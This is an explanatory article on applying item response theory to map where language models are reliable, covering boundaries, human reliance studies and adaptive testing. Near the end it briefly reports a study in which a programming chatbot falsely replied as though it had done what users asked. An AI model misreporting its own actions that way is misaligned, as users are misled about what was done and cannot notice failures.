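# Mapping where language models are reliable, for the people who use them, with item response theory

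## What item response theory measures, and what a competence map would tell a user

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that exam boards use to build and score tests. The models place test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale, and the gap between the two gives the probability of a correct answer. Researchers have applied these models to language-processing software since 2016, and now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

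For chatbot users, IRT might fix a defect of the average score. If a model answers 80% of the questions on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) correctly, users can't tell from that score which fifth of the answers will be wrong. The model might have a four in five chance of being right on any question, or it might get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. The second kind of model is far more useful, provided the user knows which questions are hard for it, and that is difficult to guess. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while AI models still could not reliably tell the time.

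Users need a competence map, which shows how often a given model succeeds at each level of difficulty in each family of tasks. A task family is a group of tasks that a user would recognise as one kind, such as tax questions or unit conversions. The model's boundary in a family is the difficulty at which its success rate falls below a stated level, such as 50% or 90%.

### From exams to language models

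According to Truong and Koyejo's Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to place attitudes and preferences on a numerical scale in 1927, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of today's IRT models in 1960. IRT became widely used in the late 1970s and 1980s, once computers were cheap enough, and it now helps build or score the TOEFL, the GRE and the SAT. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) were apparently the first to apply it to language processing, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. They had nearly 1,000 crowd workers judge whether the second sentence in each of 180 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They used the answers to estimate how hard each pair was, then placed a neural network on the same scale. The network was right on 96.5% of one group of pairs, but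 its estimated ability was slightly below that of the average crowd worker, at the 45th percentile, because nearly everybody found those pairs easy.

Ten years on, the test-takers are usually models themselves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits IRT to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, puts datasets as unlike as science questions and a word game on one scale. And the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* ranks models on a single index by treating each whole benchmark as if it were one big question. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks progress in the field.)

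### The logistic models

An item is one question or task with a scored answer. The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, needs a single number for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

$P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. $P$ depends only on the gap $\theta-b$. When ability equals difficulty, $P$ is one half, so an item's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a test-taker gets it right half the time, guessing aside. $P$ follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 1 as ability increases and falling towards 0 as it decreases.

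In the Rasch model every item has a curve of the same steepness, and real items differ in this. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, $a$, for each item:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

When the discrimination $a$ is high, a small increase in ability turns likely failure into likely success, whereas a low $a$ spreads that change over a wide range of ability. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply $a$ by a constant of 1.702, which other authors leave out. A discrimination of 1.5 in one paper can therefore mean a much steeper curve than the same value in another.

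The three-parameter model is for tests on which a test-taker can be right by luck:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The guessing parameter $c$ is the lower bound on $P$. On a multiple-choice item with four options it should be about 0.25, since a test-taker who guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. With $c$ included, $P$ is halfway between $c$ and 1 when ability equals difficulty.

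Researchers can't observe $\theta$, $a$, $b$ or $c$ directly, so they estimate them from a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. They look for the values that make this table most probable. One way is to adjust the abilities while holding the item parameters fixed, then adjust the item parameters while holding the abilities fixed, and repeat until the values barely change. Estimating the item parameters is called item calibration. Once a bank of items has been calibrated, a new test-taker can answer just some of them, and an adaptive test can choose which.

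Truong and Koyejo give the proof that under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers provide about ability. Under the two-parameter model, it also matters which items a test-taker got right, so two language models with the same accuracy can have different ability estimates.

The zero and the unit of an ability scale are conventions. In Lalor and colleagues' study, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average crowd worker. A scale built on language models is harder to interpret, because its population is whichever models the researchers chose to test. Epoch AI handles this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to those two. Ability in this sense is narrower than intelligence. Takayama and Shimizu restrict the word to performance within one benchmark domain under one evaluation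 protocol, and a competence map needs the same restriction.

### A boundary at 50% and a boundary at 90%

In this example, a model has ability 1 and every item has discrimination 1.5. For an item of difficulty 0, the gap between ability and difficulty is 1. Multiplying the gap by the discrimination gives 1.5, so the probability of a correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. The other rows are calculated the same way.

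| Difficulty of the item | Success without guessing | Success with a 25% guessing floor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.46 | 90% | 92.5% |
| 0 | 82% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 39% |

The extra points in the right-hand column come from lucky guesses. At difficulty 1 the model appears to succeed 62.5% of the time, but the figure is 50% for a user who types the same question into a chat window without answer options. Anyone who draws a map from multiple-choice results has to correct for guessing first.

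To find a boundary, turn the two-parameter formula round. The difficulty at which the success rate equals some level $p$ is

$$b_p = \theta - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p=0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so the 50% boundary equals the model's ability, here 1. At $p=0.9$ the logarithm is about 2.20, so the boundary is 1 − 2.20/1.5, or about −0.46. For 99% it is about −2.06. A user who needs nine correct answers in ten must therefore stay almost 1.5 units below the 50% boundary. A user who treated the 50% boundary as the limit of safe use would give the model many questions that it gets wrong 20%, 30% or nearly 50% of the time.

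Yet people usually report boundaries at 50%. The evaluator METR expresses AI progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses the 50% version as one of its yardsticks. This choice has a decent statistical basis, because the discrimination drops out of the formula at 50% and an error in estimating it doesn't move the boundary. Such an error does move the 90% boundary. If the true discrimination in the example were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the 90% boundary would move from −0.46 to −0.83, while the 50% boundary would stay at 1.

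Two benchmarks that are equally hard at the 50% mark can require very different gains in ability before a model is reliable on them. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's index, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula above, a model that scores 50% on both would have to gain about 10 points on the index to reach an expected score of 90% on ARC-AGI, and about 27 points to reach it on WeirdML. For comparison, GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

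A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but a language model with its randomness set to zero will often repeat its answer, as Truong and Koyejo note. For such a model, the 82% is best read as the approximate share of questions at difficulty 0 that it answers correctly. If it gets a question wrong, asking again doesn't necessarily give the user another 82% chance of a correct answer.

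### What the models take for granted

The formulas yield a usable map only if, among other conditions, a single ability accounts for the model's performance on all the items on a scale. Suppose a model has ability 2 on unit conversions and ability 0 on tax questions, but a researcher puts both on one scale and reports an ability of 1. At difficulty 1, the map then shows a 50% success rate for both task families. With a discrimination of 1.5, the true rates are 82% for conversions and 18% for tax. A user who trusts this map will throw away good conversions and accept bad tax advice, and the average score won't reveal the problem.

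This worry is plausible because Lalor and colleagues found that even one narrow task needed three separate abilities, one each for recognising that a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network was slightly below average at recognising that a sentence follows, but 1.5 standard deviations above average at recognising a contradiction.

Item response models also assume that answers are independent once ability is given, so if a language model's ability is known, its success on one item should not help predict its success on the next. Ten questions about the same contract violate this assumption, because one misread clause can make all ten answers wrong. The researcher then counts ten pieces of evidence when there is closer to one, and the boundary on the map looks more precise than it is. Errors also cluster. A user working inside a 90% boundary expects about one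 mistake in every ten answers, but instead gets several sessions without errors and then one that is wrong throughout. Test-takers can be linked as well. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related models violate the independence assumption behind their error estimates, and that asking one model the same question many times adds no new test-takers.

Item response theory also assumes that an item's properties are the same for every test-taker. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Translation could cause DIF, so *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks whether particular questions become harder or easier in another language by more than that language's overall difficulty would explain. Training data could also cause it, if one model has already seen the question and another has not.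 When the assumption fails, the labelled difficulty is wrong for the model being used, and a question that the map places safely inside the boundary may lie outside it. The risk is greatest when difficulty labels based on human test-takers are applied to a language model.

Finally, an item's success rate has to follow the S-shaped curve, and for some items it doesn't. Lalor and colleagues kept 124 of their 180 sentence pairs and discarded the rest, some because people of higher ability did no better on them, or even did worse. They could keep none of the harder pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Discarding such items is sound practice for building a test, but a competence map built this way would not cover questions of the discarded kind, which users will go on asking.

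### Following wrong answers and refusing right ones

An accurate map helps only if it changes how people use the model. Two behaviours show whether it has. Over-reliance is following a model when it is wrong, measured as the share of its wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance is rejecting a model when it is right, measured as the share of its correct answers that people reject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is a state of mind. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a chatbot has over-relied on it, even if he is sceptical of chatbots in general.

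When the model is wrong and the user's final answer is the same wrong answer, she may have followed the model or she may have made the mistake on her own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that treat such cases differently. Ten look only at the final answer and count every such case as over-reliance. Another ten ask the user for an answer before showing the model's, and count only the cases where those two answers differ, since otherwise the user has no choice to make. The other two use a third scheme. Rates from the first kind of study should not be compared with rates from the second.

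Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, take the second view. They argue that people who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage with it, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. They may be right, but people also see the two together in much ordinary chatbot use.

Reducing over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) can increase under-reliance (refusing right ones). A person who cannot tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones can only accept more or fewer answers overall, so her rates of the two errors always add up to 100%. If she accepts 70% of all answers, she accepts 70% of the wrong ones and refuses 30% of the right ones. If a warning makes her accept only 40%, over-reliance falls to 40% and under-reliance rises to 60%.

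Real people do somewhat better than this, but they show the same tendency. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had medical doctors make diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant and looked at the cases where doctor and assistant disagreed at first. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, against 40% otherwise. With about 20 doctors in each condition, these figures are imprecise, but the direction is what one would expect. Bo and colleagues tried three ways of making 400 people more careful with a chatbot's advice on logic puzzles and on guessing the number of beans in a jar. The measures tended to lower reliance on good advice as well as bad. The exception was a plain reminder to verify the answer, which made people less likely both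 to accept bad advice and to reject good advice on the logic puzzles, but did not reduce both errors on the bean task.

A competence map can reduce the total of over-reliance and under-reliance because it gives the user grounds for accepting some answers and refusing others. If the model with ability 1 answers 100 items at each of the difficulties 0, 1 and 2, with no guessing, it gets about 82, 50 and 18 right, or 150 of the 300. A user who accepts only the answers at difficulty 0 accepts 18 of the 150 wrong answers, an over-reliance of 12%, and refuses 68 of the 150 right ones, an under-reliance of 45%. The total is 57%, compared with 100% if she accepted every answer. If she also accepts the answers at difficulty 1, her over-reliance rises to 45% and her under-reliance falls to 12%.

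The map helps, but moving the cut-off still trades one error for the other. No map of this kind can eliminate both, because it shows how often the model fails at a given difficulty, not which answers are wrong. Steeper items would help more. With a discrimination of 3, the same cautious user would have an over-reliance of 3% and an under-reliance of 36%. The best cut-off depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be and how well she would do without the model.

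Her gains also depend on three assumptions in the arithmetic: that researchers can estimate the boundary for a given model and task family, that the boundary holds when the questions, the language or the version of the model changes, and that people who learn where it lies accept fewer wrong answers without giving up the right ones. The evidence on estimation comes mostly from people who build tests and benchmarks, and the evidence on behaviour comes mostly from experiments with other kinds of guidance. Nobody seems yet to have given users a map built with IRT and studied how they use it.

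## How people guess where a model will succeed

Without a competence map, people have to guess where a model will succeed from the answers they have already seen. A user who watches a chatbot solve a college physics problem may conclude that it can do elementary maths, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalization function. It takes one question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

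### From one answer to the next

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which are meant to be difficult for language models. The survey yielded 18,972 before-and-after estimates across these 79 tasks.

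Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage.

They also used BERT to model the human generalization function, and tested it on 492 new pairs of questions. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which had changed them about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and GPT-4 scored 64% after seeing ten examples. So people generalise in fairly regular ways, and the wording of the questions is enough to predict much of it. Wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. BERT's average predicted probability of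 a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

### How a better model can serve its users worse

Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions, 50 on single-variable calculus and 100 on multivariable calculus. (The example is adapted from Vafa and colleagues, with numbers added.) Model A can do only the arithmetic. The user sees it fail at calculus, gives it only the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier calculus too, and gives it all 250 questions. It gets 200 right and 50 wrong.

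If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right answer helps her, model B is worth 150 and model A is worth 100. If a wrong answer harms her nine times as much as a right answer helps, model A is still worth 100, but model B is worth 200 − 450, or −250. She would then be better off with model A, even though model B can do everything model A can and more. The loss comes from her mistake about the boundary, and it grows with the harm each error does.

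To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each combination of a belief and an answer:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence earns points when the model is right, and doubt earns points, weighted by $\alpha$, when it is wrong. A person with a given $\alpha$ should give the model a question when $b$ is at least $\alpha(1-b)$, or equivalently $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. An $\alpha$ of 1 describes a user who hands over anything she thinks the model is more likely to get right than wrong, and an $\alpha$ of 99 describes one who wants to be 99% sure. Dividing the average score by the highest possible average puts it between 0 and 1.

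| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at 50%. At 99%, where nearly all of the score depends on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, GPT-4 had the worst score and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best. This is probably because people see GPT-4 answer more questions correctly and become more confident in it, including on questions that it goes on to get wrong.

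This evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The gap between first and last place at 99% is 0.013, or one or two percentage points in average belief. The beliefs are BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions, not participants' reports about GPT-4. The score also averages over all the sampled questions, including those a cautious user would not have asked. The arithmetic in the calculus example is correct, but the table shows only a small effect of that kind.

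A smaller test in the same paper used people's actual beliefs. Participants saw answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, some from people and some from language models, without knowing which were which. The more confident they were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. For language models, participants' confidence was only loosely related to whether the model got the next question right.

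### Marking a chatbot like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge a chatbot much as an examiner would judge a student. In their account, which draws partly on item response theory, people assume that the chatbot has some level of ability, that its chance of success falls as questions get harder, and that failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

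The last of these follows from the Rasch model. Suppose a test-taker's ability is either 1 or −1. On an easy item of difficulty −2, the weaker candidate fails 27% of the time and the stronger one 5%, so a failure makes the odds of the lower ability almost six times as high. On a hard item of difficulty 2, the failure rates are 95% and 73%, so a failure makes those odds only 1.3 times as high. People who lose faith in a chatbot after a silly mistake are therefore reasoning correctly if the question was easy for chatbots, but they go wrong by judging its difficulty by how hard it would be for a person.

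Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. The 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and its success on a question was unrelated to how many people got it wrong. But for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a question wrong, participants lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by about three points, and their forecast for another person by six or seven. They also lowered their forecasts more when ChatGPT had failed a question that most people get right.

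Even after practice, many people misjudged when to rely on an AI. In a second experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI to answer a question, and learned each time whether their choice had got it right. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard questions. Humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants found this policy, and 34% still wanted the AI for everything after 60 rounds. When it appeared as an anonymous black box, 73% found the best policy and 15% wanted the AI for everything.

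People also seem to expect a model to have a single ability when it has several. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how many questions another person or an AI had got right. The researchers then fitted an item response model to these estimates to infer how able participants believed the other party to be in each topic. Participants noticed strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's, even though the researchers had matched the AI's scores to the person's in each topic. Even participants who saw the true scores after every set had not reached the right estimates for each topic by the end. A user makes the same mistake when she judges a model's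 unit conversions and tax answers on one scale. The AI systems in this study predate today's chatbots, so the findings may not apply to them.

### Mistakes on questions that look easy

Human guesses would be good enough if models failed mainly where people expect them to. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* for 32 models of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. The researchers asked people how hard they expected questions to be, and used the replies to place every question on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that an average person would certainly fail. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores 97.

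With few exceptions, models succeeded less often on questions that people expected to be harder. But even at low difficulty, users could almost never stop worrying about errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly at medium and high difficulty, and many of the errors on easy questions remained. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

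In IRT terms, success fell as expected difficulty rose, but the curve was too flat. In the earlier example, lowering the discrimination from 1.5 to 0.5 would move the 90% boundary from a difficulty of −0.46 to about −3.4, and a user might have no questions that easy. A person can therefore be right that harder questions are riskier and still badly misjudge how easy a question must be for the risk to be small.

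This may also explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found no relationship. Their school mathematics questions covered a narrower range of difficulty than the additions that Zhou and colleagues used, which involved numbers from one to a hundred digits long. A gradual trend could easily be missed over the narrower range.

Failures are also harder to notice in the newer models. Older models often gave no usable answer, but in the versions tuned to follow instructions, plausible wrong answers largely replaced these non-answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' output, participants often marked wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could see were hard. Only easy additions and many of the anagrams were reasonably safe, because anyone can verify those answers.

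All of these models are obsolete, and none of them used outside tools or the long step-by-step reasoning of current systems. Nobody seems to have repeated either this study or the survey by Vafa and colleagues with current models. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common such failures are. The closest thing to an update is *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people failed in all three attempts. The study measured how people performed, not what they expected, but a user who assumed this model would fail where people did would have been wrong about most of those 43 puzzles.

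### Beliefs of recent users

The evidence on users themselves is more recent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how people use the same assistant across different tasks. The 240 participants were real people, and the "controlled simulations" in the subtitle refer to the AI, whose outputs the researchers scripted in advance. Participants worked through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and the assistant had a different fixed accuracy on each.

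Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. If they finished one task believing it ten points more accurate, they began the next believing it three or four points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, which seems a little harsh, since a person who knows nothing about a new task has some reason to start from the old one. It is more worrying that participants then revised their beliefs only about half as far as probability theory requires. Where the evidence justified moving from 70% to 80%, they would have stopped near 75%. Their beliefs about accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted the assistant's output.

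One recent experiment goes against the idea that silly mistakes are especially off-putting. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams, with errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money to use the tool. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five. People who saw errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who saw errors on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The easy errors did lower expectations of AI's usefulness more, so beliefs may have changed more than bids. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of errors as long as they can see what it is. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because all the errors fell at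 one end of a short series.

Outside the laboratory, feedback is rarely so clear. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024, held with a free chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume a feature that the chatbot lacked, such as web access, the ability to run code, or a memory of earlier sessions, though some of these users may just have been testing it. Only a minority of the conversations contained a plain refusal, and in others the chatbot falsely replied as though it had done what the user asked. These misunderstandings are about features rather than difficulty, but in both cases users can't learn from a failure if they mistake it for a success.

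Accurate beliefs about where a model succeeds would not by themselves stop people from using it out of habit. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants expected to use AI to work out what day it would be two days after Monday, but more than 21% did so when they had the chance.

Everyday experience is therefore a poor guide to a model's boundary. That is a reason to offer people something better, but these studies don't show that people would believe or use a map. Participants had to infer the boundary from examples or scores. People who update only halfway on evidence they have seen themselves might also discount a researcher's chart, or they might defer to it too readily. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which some participants would be told the tool's error pattern, but they have not yet run it.

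## Adaptive tests of language models, and how many models a question bank needs

People are bad at guessing where a model stops being reliable, so someone has to measure it. A competence map requires these measurements in every task family and again for every new model, and full benchmarks are expensive to run that often. Adaptive tests, which some nursing and medical licensing exams use, need fewer questions because they choose each one based on the answers so far. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate that putting one model through a medical benchmark of 59,254 questions would cost about $1,475, while an adaptive test would cost less than $5.

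### How an adaptive test works

Once researchers have calibrated a bank of items, a program tests a new model in these steps:

1. It assumes a middling ability, usually 0.
2. It finds the unused item that would give the most information about a model of that ability.
3. It puts the item to the model, scores the answer and updates the ability estimate.
4. It calculates how precise the estimate is. If the estimate is precise enough, the test ends. Otherwise the program goes back to step 2.

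"Information" has an exact meaning here. Under the two-parameter model, the information in an item is

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

where $a$ is the item's discrimination and $P$ is the probability that the model gets it right. $P(1-P)$ is largest when $P$ is one half, so the best items are those that the model has an even chance of getting right. With a discrimination of 1.5, such an item has an information of 0.56. An item that the model gets right 90% of the time has 0.20, and one that it gets right 99% of the time has only 0.02, because the answer was hardly in doubt. Discrimination enters as a square, so one item with a discrimination of 3 is worth four with a discrimination of 1.5.

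Lucky guesses make answers less informative. When an item's difficulty equals the model's ability, a 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options lowers the item's information from 0.56 to 0.34. It then takes about 33 such items to provide as much information as 20 items that can't be guessed.

Suppose every item in the bank has a discrimination of 1.5 and no guessing floor, and the program initially assumes that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model gets it right, the estimate rises to 0.53, which is the average of all possible abilities, weighted by how common each is and how likely a model with that ability is to answer the item correctly. The next item therefore has a difficulty of about 0.53. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate falls to 0.12. Later answers move the estimate less and less.

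Real programs add some safeguards. The one in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) picks each question at random from the five most informative, so that the test does not lean too heavily on one type of question. It asks at least 30 questions, so that a few lucky answers don't end the test too early, and at most 500.

### What twenty questions can tell a user

The precision in step 4 is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the ability estimate. It is one over the square root of the total information:

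$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum I}}$$

Twenty ideally placed items with a discrimination of 1.5 have a total information of 11.25, which gives a standard error of about 0.30. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.58, to either side of the estimate.

An error of 0.58 in a model's estimated ability can leave a user unsure whether the model is usually right or usually wrong on a question, even on a scale where most test-takers fall between −2 and 2. When a question's difficulty equals the model's estimated ability, the map gives a success rate of 50%. The true rate is 29% if the model's ability is 0.58 lower than estimated, and 71% if it is 0.58 higher.

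Better items don't solve this problem. If the discrimination were 3, the standard error would be half as large, but the success curve would be twice as steep, so the range would still be 29% to 71%. Twenty adaptively chosen questions estimate the success rate at that difficulty about as precisely as asking 20 questions of that difficulty and counting the right answers. Steeper items do narrow the band of difficulties in which the user is unsure. With IRT, the same answers also give estimates for easier and harder questions, as long as the curve has the right shape.

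| Questions per task family | Range when the map gives 50% | Range when the map gives 90% | Questions for 30 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29–71% | 79–96% | 600 |
| 50 | 36–64% | 84–94% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 40–60% | 86–93% | 3,000 |
| 400 | 45–55% | 88–92% | 12,000 |

These ranges are the best case, since they assume that every item is ideally placed and that the researchers know its difficulty and discrimination exactly. Even then, a map with 30 task families needs 3,000 questions per model to get within ten percentage points at the 50% mark, and one or two of its 30 intervals will probably miss the true value. Calibration requires far more answers. If each family had a bank of 400 items and 200 models answered all of them, the researchers would have to collect 2.4 million answers before any user saw the map. They could collect fewer by using results in one family to inform the estimate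 in another, but only if models' abilities in the two families are correlated.

### Short tests against full ones

Li and colleagues ran the largest trial of adaptive testing on language models. They used answers to five benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. For each benchmark, they calibrated the question bank on between 3,467 and 4,680 models, and several hundred others took the adaptive test. The table gives the results for the strictest version, which stops once the standard error falls to 0.1. Each error in the table is the average distance between a model's adaptive result and its result on the whole bank.

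| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Items asked | Ability error (100 random items) | Score error in points (100 random items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, everyday common sense | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 (0.240) | 2.0 (2.4) |
| TruthfulQA, common falsehoods | 627 | 48 | 0.064 (0.103) | 2.3 (2.1) |
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 (0.167) | 4.8 (4.9) |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 (0.150) | 3.9 (2.6) |
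| ARC, school science | 839 | 89 | 0.084 (0.183) | 3.2 (2.9) |

Asking 41 questions instead of 5,600 saves a lot of testing. On all five benchmarks, the adaptive test estimated ability at least as well as 100 random questions did. The random questions gave better estimates of the percentage of correct answers on three of the five, and that percentage is closer to what a user wants to know, though the adaptive test used fewer questions each time.

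The standard error used in the stopping rule also seems to understate the actual error. If the standard error were 0.1, the average error in ability would be about 0.08. The average error was close to that on TruthfulQA and ARC, but about twice as large on the other three benchmarks. One likely reason is that the program tends to choose items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by chance.

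*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers split their models into two halves, calibrated the items on each half, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. An item that happens to divide a small group of models perfectly gets an enormous discrimination estimate in that group, but not in the next. When the researchers added a penalty against extreme values, the items kept 68% and 76%. But if the items' true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, a test that reports a standard error of 0.30 has a true standard error of about 0.44.

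Li and colleagues also report that 23% to 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Both rankings use the whole bank, so the moves don't come from shortening the test. Two models that each got 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard items and the other on the easy ones. Ten places is a small move among thousands of models, and on GSM8K ability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. But the ability rankings were more consistent. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande in half at random, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.98 by ability and 0.94 by accuracy.

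Zheng and colleagues ran the medical trial on 38 models, from very small ones to OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their 2,815 questions come from a Chinese exam for medical students and are not public, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. More than 40,000 students had answered the questions, which makes the calibration much more reliable than one based on any set of language models. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, with a typical error of 0.15. Testing a model took 8 minutes instead of nearly 7 hours.

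Most of this reduction in questions comes from accepting a less precise estimate than 2,815 questions would give. Choosing questions adaptively accounts for a smaller part. In the researchers' simulations, an adaptive test needed 58 questions on average to reach a precision that took 89 randomly chosen questions.

The short test also ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank, which is hard to believe. On the full bank, o1 has an ability of 2.25 and Gemini Pro 2.24, and several other adjacent pairs are just as close. With a standard error near 0.3, the short test should order such a pair correctly only slightly more than half the time. The agreement deserves some caution until somebody repeats the study.

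The bank also had too few hard questions for the best models. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, well below o1's ability. An ideal adaptive test would have given o1 questions it gets right half the time, but o1 got 90% of its questions right. It needed 73 questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23.

The narrow spread of difficulties matters even more to a user. Most questions in the bank lie within 0.4 of the average difficulty, and their discrimination is close to 1. Under the two-parameter formula, o1's chance of answering correctly would vary only from about 87% to 94% across these questions. A competence map of this exam would therefore add very little to o1's average score of 91%, however precisely the researchers measured the model's ability. The map would be more useful if the bank contained both much easier and much harder questions.

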